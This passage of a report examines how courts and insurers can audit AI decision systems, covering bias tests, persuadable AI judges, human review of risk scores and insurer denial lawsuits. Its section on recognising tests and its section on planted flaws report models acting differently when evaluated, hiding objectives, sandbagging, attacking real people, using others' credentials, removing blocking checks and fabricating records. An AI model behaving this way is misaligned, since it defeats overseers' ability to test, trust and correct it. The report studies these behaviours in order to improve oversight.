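The order of the list mattered at least as much as race or sex. The person listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white defendant first could therefore mistake an effect of list order for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran's remedy was to disguise the comparison. Each disguised ranking contained four applications of different quality, under names from different racial groups. Across the whole set, every group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position, so a consistent difference between groups would have to come from the names. When the researchers asked the models in an open question what these requests were for, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. (With a multiple-choice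 question the figure was 70%, but it was 74% for similar rankings in which all the names came from one group, so the question itself was probably suggesting the answer.)

An audit may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. To check this, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran their analysis again. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The method was reliable for disparities of 0.25 or more, although the disparities researchers disagree about are smaller.

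The bail auditor could take a copy of the court's records, change 50 of 1,000 recommendations for one group from release to detention, and give the copy to a colleague who doesn't know about the change. If the colleague reports no disparity, then a report of no disparity in the real records is very weak evidence that there is none.

Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their results as proof that the models are fair. With extra data, they ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the charity study, but they couldn't for lending or triage. Names were the only sign of race, so the study would have missed prejudice triggered only by dialect. The prompts were also short, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could, though a court might leave it on.

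The list-position effect can be far larger in other systems. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited 12 models on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about people. Some were a new kind of model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text, and companies already use one of these to score job candidates. Across 1,638,000 decisions, swapping two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of a model's choices, depending on the model.

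A model's behaviour can also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. The commercial model in that audit chose "unknown" for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, but the probabilities behind its answers still leaned towards the stereotype. In an earlier study, such models confidently picked stereotyped answers when researchers removed the "unknown" option. A bail system that can refer doubtful cases to a judge might therefore pass an audit, then make biased decisions if a court short of judges removes that option.

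### Systems that a skilled advocate can sway

In a real bail hearing, the prosecutor and the defence both argue their case, and one of them may be much better at it. An audit that uses neutral summaries of the facts won't detect whether the system favours whichever side argues better.

Suttle and Lillis tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The real judges had disagreed in each appeal, so the right answer was open to dispute. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Another set of models acted as judges, in 20 configurations. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would have ruled for each advocate about half the time.

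Every judge favoured some advocates over others. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won on average between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The researchers also reversed the order of the two sides, and in a separate test they gave each judge only an argument against the side that judge had originally chosen. The table shows the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most unequal pairing | Decisions that changed when the order was reversed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
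|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano appears to be the most independent judge on the first measure, but it changed more than half its decisions when the order of the arguments changed, about as many as if it had decided by coin toss. Most one-sided arguments also swayed it. Suttle and Lillis suggest that small models may seem hard to persuade because they can't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. An auditor needs more than one of these tests to find out whether the bail system can resist a clever prosecutor.

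The auditor should include difficult cases, because that is where the quality of the argument is most likely to decide the result. She doesn't need to know the right answer. She can give the system the same file with a strong argument for detention and a weak one for release, then with the strengths reversed, and run each version with the arguments in both orders. If the result changes, it depends on something other than the facts and the law.

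She should also include files in which only the prosecution has made an argument, because Ames may have no lawyer, or one who met him ten minutes earlier. In the one-sided test, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% for one version of Qwen3-32B. Several models also changed more of their decisions when the prompt included their own earlier decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 55% with its earlier decision in the prompt, compared with 11% when it saw only the argument. So the auditor has to test the system in the format the court uses, especially if judges can ask it to reconsider.

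Experienced lawyers may be unable to predict which arguments will persuade an AI judge. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100. Neither ranked GPT-4o as the worst advocate, though the AI judges consistently did. Once an AI judge is in use, lawyers will learn what works by trying it, so the arguments filed in court will gradually become more effective than those the auditor tested.

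Some persuasion is desirable, since the doctor's letter about Ames's hospital stay ought to change the recommendation. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that legal content matters. An advocate with the arguments from the real case beat the same advocate without them in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. They don't propose a correct level of persuadability. They consider it a political question how much a court should let the result depend on the advocate.

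### Models that recognise a test

The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study recognised obvious fairness tests, and other researchers have found that this ability, known as evaluation awareness, is increasing. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that signs of it had risen from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for an experimental model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a single trend.

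A model can suspect a test and still behave normally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measure, which Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity during audits. This evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how to correct the audit's results.

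Some experiments suggest that models behave better during tests. Hobbhahn described research in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

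Models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to check this. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but correctly describing its purpose raised their scores considerably, and incorrectly describing it lowered them.

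The test cases matched real work only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. The test was still useful for comparing models, since OpenAI reports that those with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. An auditor of bail systems might likewise be able to tell which of two systems is better without knowing how often either one will fail in court.

For Ames, the error could be in either direction. If the bail system infers from a set of paired files that someone is checking for racial bias, it may treat minority defendants more favourably than it does in court. If it infers that someone is checking whether it is tough enough on repeat offenders, it may recommend detention more often than usual.

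*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. If a developer tries to excuse bad audit results by arguing that the model knew the defendants weren't real, these findings are a reason to reject that excuse.

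Much of this evidence comes from long tasks in which a model uses software tools, and small inconsistencies in a simulated tool can reveal that the task is a test. A bail recommendation is simpler because the system receives a file and returns an answer. The auditor can therefore use real files in the court's own format, and Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings suggest that models don't readily recognise a well-designed test of this kind. Better still, she can sample recommendations that the system has already made in live cases, when there was no test to recognise. She would still need tests to see whether changing a fact in a file changes the recommendation.

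Training can also make a test less informative, even if the model never recognises the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases resembling one of their behavioural tests. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results in separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which was much less like the test, improved its results in the audits too. If the bail system's developer has seen last year's audit files, the auditor should write new ones of a different kind.

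### Searching for a planted flaw

All the methods so far test for problems the auditor has thought of in advance. To test whether auditors can discover a problem nobody has described to them, researchers plant one in a model and ask the auditors to search for it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated system that graded its answers in training, even when users wouldn't want it. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams then looked for anything worrying, without knowing the objective.

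Three teams found it. They questioned the model and could also examine its internal workings and training data. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. With four teams and one model, the experiment can't show how often auditors succeed, but it suggests that an auditor who can only submit files to the bail system may miss a flaw that one with full access would find.

A similar exercise, published by AISI in December 2025, tested ten methods for detecting models that deliberately perform below their ability. The auditors couldn't reliably distinguish those models from honest ones.

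Auditors who can find planted flaws may not be as good at finding accidental ones. Auditors in these games know there may be something to find, and a planted flaw can leave unusually clear evidence. Marks and colleagues created theirs partly by training the model on documents that described what the grading system supposedly rewarded, so a team could find clues by searching the training data. If a bail system learns from thousands of ordinary case records to overestimate the risk of releasing homeless defendants, no document will describe the flaw.

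Auditors find some accidental flaws. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search its models for misbehaviour, and the agents change the tasks as they search. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. We can't tell from these discoveries how many flaws the agents missed.

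Planting flaws in a system makes it possible to estimate roughly how many others an audit missed. Suppose the court's technicians secretly plant ten flaws in a copy of the bail system, and the auditors find six of them along with three that nobody planted. If the accidental flaws were as easy to find as the planted ones, the auditors would have found about 60% of those too, leaving about two of five undiscovered. If accidental flaws are harder to find, more than two probably remain.

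## What human review of each decision catches

Some wrong recommendations will reach the court even after a thorough audit. The fifth premise of the argument for auditing is that the judge who reads Ames's file will notice when the system is wrong about him and overrule it. She can fail to do this by trusting the system too much, and she can also make mistakes by trusting it too little.

### Two ways for a reviewer to go wrong

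Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A judge with this bias sees "detain" at the top of the file, skims the rest for reasons to agree, and misses a doctor's letter on page 40. The opposite mistake is overriding good advice, which people usually do selectively. A judge might follow the system for most defendants but ignore it when the charge sounds frightening or the defendant makes a good impression.

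A judge who overrides correct recommendations can cancel out the benefit of catching wrong ones. Suppose 100 of the system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the judge catches half of them, correcting 50 mistakes. If she also overrides one in 18 of the 900 correct recommendations, she adds 50 new mistakes. The court still makes 100 wrong decisions, the same number as if she had signed everything unread.

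More generally, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of correct ones that she overrides. The better the system, the harder this is to satisfy. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and she still caught half, overriding about one in 100 of the correct ones would cancel the benefit.

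### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can improve on the system's advice only if she has something the system lacks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, divides the information that reaches a judge into three parts. X is the recorded facts that the tool also has, such as age and earlier arrests. U is relevant facts that only the judge has, such as the defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. The tool's prediction is f(X) and the judge's is g(X, U, ε), where f and g are the ways they turn information into predictions.

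If the bail system reads only a form with a box for missed hearings, the doctor's letter belongs to U, and Ames's lawyer can hand it to the judge. If the judge gets only a printout of the recommendation and its reasons, she can spot a wrong address but not much else. She also needs time to read the letter, and a court that buys an AI system to get through more cases has a motive to give her less time.

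Judges have the legal authority to disagree with an AI's recommendation, but a clerk or an insurance company's employee may have a manager who counts how often they disagree.

Finally, she needs feedback to learn which of her disagreements with the system were right. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well, but they found out immediately whether each prediction was correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did considerably worse in similar experiments without this feedback. Since nobody learns how jailed defendants would have behaved, a bail judge gets feedback on a disagreement only when she releases someone the system recommended detaining. A habit of jailing people the system recommended releasing could therefore last her whole career.

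### How judges respond to risk scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that risk scores cause automation bias in court, which lawyers have worried about. The research they drew on was published between 2010 and 2025, and most of it came from the United States. Judges often overrode the scores. In Virginia, which introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, the tool's recommendations had less influence over time.

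Laboratory experiments also found modest effects. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone.

The effects of risk tools on jailing are harder to judge. A 2019 analysis combined 22 studies of courts that had adopted the tools and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. In a court that used to jail 40% of defendants, that would lower the share to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

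One reason for the modest effects is that the scores give judges little information. A tool's AUC is how often it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended than to one who didn't, so a useless tool would get 50% and a perfect one 100%. Published estimates for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, run from 64% to 73%. Judges also have aims besides prediction. A judge may agree that an offender is low-risk and still send him to prison because the crime was serious.

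Selective overriding can also remove some of the tool's benefit. Virginia's judges tended to be more lenient than the tool advised with some groups, defined by age, marital status or employment, but they gave black offenders longer sentences than the advice implied. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges in New York gave too much weight to the current charge, often releasing high-risk people charged with something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A judge who adjusts a risk score on that basis will often make it less accurate.

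### The trial in Dane County

Many of these studies looked at courts before and after they adopted a tool, so other changes in the same period could explain the results. The first randomised trial in real courtrooms took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues published an analysis of it in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the score, and by the score alone.

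The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the three ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers gave the judge the assessment in randomly chosen hearings. The table compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, which the researchers also calculated for the hearings where the judge didn't see them.

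| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, score advised cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, score advised a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge and score agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 10. Most of the agreement did not depend on seeing the score, since the judge's decision matched it 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who had the score followed it, but in the trial's own figures that rate is 75.5%.) The score moved the judge towards cash bail in some hearings and away from it in others, so the overall use of cash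 bail hardly changed.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to define what counted as a mistake. The judge could impose cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. The researchers could observe only the second kind of mistake.

Random assignment lets the researchers compare how often the judge wrongly imposed cash bail in each group, without knowing how many defendants would have come to court on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 560 in each get a signature bond and come to court. If 700 in each group would have come to court on a signature bond, the judge wrongly imposed cash bail on 140 in each. If the true number was 650, the judge wrongly imposed it on 90 in each. The difference between the groups is zero either way, because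 random assignment makes the number who would have come to court about the same in both.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The overall rate of mistakes stayed the same.

The score alone never decided bail in the trial, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have compared with the judge. They could see what happened after the 357 hearings where the judge chose a signature bond against the score's advice. But in the 159 where the judge imposed cash bail against its advice, they couldn't see what would have happened with a signature bond. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the score alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes. It tended to recommend cash bail for people who didn't need it. A language model in the judge's place would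 also have done worse than the judge, though the models available in 2024 were much weaker than today's.

So the judge kept many of the tool's mistakes from taking effect, as the fifth premise requires. But the court would apparently have decided just as well without the tool. Another tool might have helped more. The algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York's records learned complex patterns from the data, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points with weights rounded to whole numbers. But the New York gains came from simulations, and a tool that predicts better than judges still won't help if judges override it in the wrong cases.

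### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In Dane County, the judge held a hearing and had the score as extra information. At some US health insurers, software evaluates a claim first and a doctor signs afterwards. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had signed claim denials in batches. Cigna's software, PxDx, compared each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for it, and marked the claim for denial if it didn't match. (This is simple matching, though news reports often call it AI.) Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 25,000 hours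 if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

"We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. The doctors had no time, and according to former employees they didn't see the patient's records, so they had no independent information either.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and ruled in his favour.

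Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. Nobody has published the share of these denials that were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so there would have been little feedback from them.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Drozd also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained.

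On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable for filing arguments about this request that runs until March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica described.

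### The dispute over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm its subsidiary naviHealth uses to estimate how many days of nursing or rehabilitation a patient will need after leaving hospital. The algorithm compares the patient with about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

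The plaintiffs allege that the algorithm overrode doctors' judgments. A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News in 2023 that the company uses the algorithm as a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow official criteria and the patient's plan (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*). UnitedHealth took the same position in June 2026, saying that the algorithm doesn't dictate how long patients can stay (The Spokesman-Review, *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors*).

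Staff's freedom to disagree with the estimate matters more than what the company calls it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to averages rather than to each patient, but even then it would have discouraged staff from granting extra days.

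The 90% error rate that news reports often give for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals can't be used as the error rate for all patients.

Better figures come from the inspector general of the US health department, whose office examined 19 insurers' decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. In HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, it reports that patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials, and that the insurers reversed 95% of those. So out of every 100 denials, the insurers themselves later reversed about 17 and upheld one. The other 82 went unchallenged. If those were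 all correct, 17% of the denials were wrong, and if none were, 99% were. (Some reversals may reflect new documents and not a mistake in the first review.)

NaviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures concern admission, while Lokken's case is about how long coverage lasted, so they don't directly measure how often nH Predict is wrong. They suggest that the first human review at naviHealth let many bad denials through, and that a second review caught them when a patient or doctor pushed for one.

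The lawsuit hasn't yet settled what part the algorithm played. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims to go ahead because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the source code or data.

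The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). By October the case was moving towards a decision on whether it could proceed as a class action.

### An AI that drafts the award

The designers of one arbitration system planned its review more carefully. Businesses often agree to have a private arbitrator settle their disputes instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described as the first AI tool that a major arbitration body had deployed to generate awards. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and both parties have to opt in. The association trained it on more than 1,500 of its past construction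 awards, then refined it with expert-labelled examples.

In the process described on AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties first submit their documents and check the AI's summaries of them. The AI then identifies the issues and writes an analysis, which the parties can confirm or edit. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis with the parties' comments and evaluates the outcome. The arbitrator can revise the result before issuing the award, according to AAA-ICDR's launch statement.

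Letting the parties check the summaries is a good idea because they know the dispute best, and each has a reason to object if the AI leaves out a document that helps them. In a bail case, Ames's lawyer could point out that the summary mentions the missed hearing but not the hospital stay. The check would work less well if Ames, unlike most construction companies in a dispute, had no lawyer.

The human arbitrator is in a weaker position, since the AI has already organised the case and proposed an answer. The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. If much of that comes from the arbitrator spending less time on the documents, the review is less thorough. As a precaution, the arbitrator could write down a provisional decision before seeing the AI's.

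The AI arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). No figures seem to be public on how often arbitrators change its proposals. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because a change rate of 2% could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators aren't reading them. The association could test how carefully arbitrators read by planting errors, such as a missed payment, in drafts for old cases and counting how many they notice.

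### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring a human reviewer can do more harm than good. People don't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. Yet agencies adopt algorithms that may be inaccurate, unfair or too inflexible for the decisions they inform, because human oversight seems to address those concerns. The oversight policy gives everyone a false sense of security, reduces scrutiny of the algorithm and lets the agency avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

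The Cigna case fits this argument well. A doctor had signed Van Terheyden's denial letter, which implied that a doctor had considered his claim. An unsigned letter from a computer would have been more honest and perhaps easier to challenge. In a bail court, officials could answer every criticism of the system by saying that a judge makes the final decision. A judge who jailed Ames by mistake could then say that she had relied on a system the court had approved.

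Green's argument depends on the claim that reviewers don't correct mistakes, but the Dane County trial is evidence against a sweeping version of that claim. The judge departed from the score in about a quarter of the hearings and made fewer mistakes than the score alone would have. The trial does little to weaken Green's conclusion about adopting tools, though. If the county had kept the score because a judge was there to correct it, the county would have kept a tool that apparently brought no benefit.

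Defenders of human review can reply that it works under the right conditions. The best recent evidence is a study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and others did worse. To find out why, the researchers searched the case reports for details the algorithm hadn't used, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and whether the defendant lived in another state.

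The judges who outperformed the algorithm seemed to make good use of this extra information. They were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this says little about whether someone will misbehave before trial. Adding the extra information to a model improved its predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions for the other judges, which suggests that those judges were responding to noise. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from just 62 judges.

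It also doesn't prove that training would turn one kind of judge into the other, but it suggests what feedback to give judges. A court could tell a judge that, of the 40 defendants from other states whom she released last year, 38 came to every hearing. For the out-of-state defendants she jailed, it could show her how similar defendants behaved after other judges released them.

A court can also test its own review before relying on it. It could withhold the system's recommendation in a random half of hearings, as the researchers did in Dane County, and compare the mistakes judges make with and without the recommendation. A more direct test for Ames would be to give judges files from closed cases in which the system overlooks a doctor's letter, and count how many judges find the letter.

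## Who may inspect AI used in courts, and what the rules require

This report has so far assumed that the auditor of the bail system has thousands of past recommendations, permission to submit altered files and sometimes access to the model's internal workings. The sixth premise of the argument for auditing is that real auditors get such access and that someone acts on what they find. In the best-known American case on a court's use of a risk score, the defendant couldn't even see the formula used to score him.

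### The secret formula in Loomis's file

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges involving a car that police had linked to a drive-by shooting. The report that state officials prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. The judge referred to the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he couldn't test the accuracy of the scores because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated its formula as a trade secret.

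The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that although the COMPAS method was secret, he could check the information behind his scores, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire. But the court barred judges from relying on the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it required a written warning in any sentencing report that contains them. The warning must state that the developer keeps its method secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. At the time, it also had to state that nobody had finished validating COMPAS on Wisconsin's own population.

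Checking the inputs would let Ames have his file corrected if it recorded two missed hearings when there was only one. He still wouldn't learn how much the missed hearing counted against him, or whether having no address counted twice as much. The warning doesn't help, because it identifies what nobody has checked but gives the judge no way to check it.

In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), most of them computer scientists, call an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face". They argue that a defendant and his lawyer need to know what data the system used, where the data came from and how the system got from the data to its recommendation. They consider publishing the source code insufficient and generally unnecessary. They also argue that independent testers should be able to confirm that the system performs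 as its developer claims.

Developers object that inspection would reveal trade secrets and discourage innovation. Moore and colleagues reply that secrecy may be acceptable in a system that recommends films, but not in one that helps decide whether someone goes to jail. They also cite software for analysing DNA evidence. Independent studies eventually found important flaws in systems that had been used in thousands of cases. A government can require inspection in its contracts before it buys a system.

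Moore and colleagues also want audits to be local. A risk score may be biased in one city but not in another, because policing and populations differ. It can also go out of date, for instance when a new programme that keeps offenders out of jail lowers the risk some defendants pose. California requires an audit of its pretrial risk tools every three years, and Moore and colleagues want other states to do the same.

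Their standard suits a points-based score, whose logic fits on a page. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can yet fully explain to a defendant how the model reached its recommendation. A court that applied the standard strictly would have to keep language models out of bail decisions, while a court that applied it loosely would rely mostly on independent testing, which depends on how much access the testers have.

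### An audit without the operator's help

Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Among other things, it estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend or to break the conditions of temporary leave, and its ratings can influence decisions about leave and parole. Eticas, a Barcelona organisation that audits algorithms, audited RisCanvi without the operator's cooperation, using interviews and publicly available data, and published the results in 2024. It concluded that the people affected by RisCanvi knew little about it and that the tool didn't offer adequate guarantees of fairness or reliability.

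An audit like this needs nobody's permission, and the operator can't suppress the results. ProPublica's audit of COMPAS was similar, though ProPublica could get individual scores through a public records request. But the operator can always reply that its own data would give a different result. Eticas couldn't settle such a dispute, because it couldn't run the same prisoner's details through RisCanvi twice with one fact changed. An operator that withholds the relevant data shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt, but withholding it doesn't make the outsider's figures more precise.

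### What each kind of access reveals

Suppose the auditor suspects that Ames's postcode is pushing the bail system towards detention. How much she can find out depends on what she is allowed to see.

Someone inspecting the system with only its past recommendations might find that it advised detention for 60% of defendants from a particular defendant's district and 40% of defendants elsewhere. People in that district may have missed more hearings. The inspector can adjust for this if her records include missed hearings, but the system may have used facts that her records leave out.

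If she can submit files of her own, she can run a counterfactual test on the postcode, which gives much stronger evidence. But if the files go through the developer's computers, the developer can see which ones are hers and could, in principle, have the system treat them differently.

She can learn things from the developer's documents that she couldn't learn from any number of test files. They may show that the developer tried leaving the postcode out, found that accuracy barely changed, and kept the postcode anyway. A change log may show that the court's system switched to a new model in June, so half of her sample came from a system no longer in use. Because the developer wrote these documents, she should check them against the system's behaviour wherever she can.

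With a copy of the system, she can run as many tests as she likes without the developer watching. She can also search the training data and examine the model's internal activity, as the successful teams could in Anthropic's exercise with a planted flaw.

Disputes about access often centre on source code. This made sense for older tools such as points-based scores, where the formula explains nearly everything about the tool. The code that runs a language model reveals much less, because the model's behaviour comes mainly from the data it learned from and the numbers that training adjusted. A court may not have the data or the numbers. The supplier of the Los Angeles court's drafting tool uses other companies' models, so the court can't give an auditor what those companies keep private.

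### Brazil's audits for rights and bias

Brazil's rules come from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees every court except the Supreme Federal Court. CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires courts to check at every stage, including updates and retraining, that their AI systems are compatible with fundamental rights, particularly those in the constitution and in Brazil's treaties. The preamble lists both technical qualities and values that audits should examine: security, data protection, performance, reliability, discriminatory bias, the relationship between inputs and outputs, and compliance with law and ethics.

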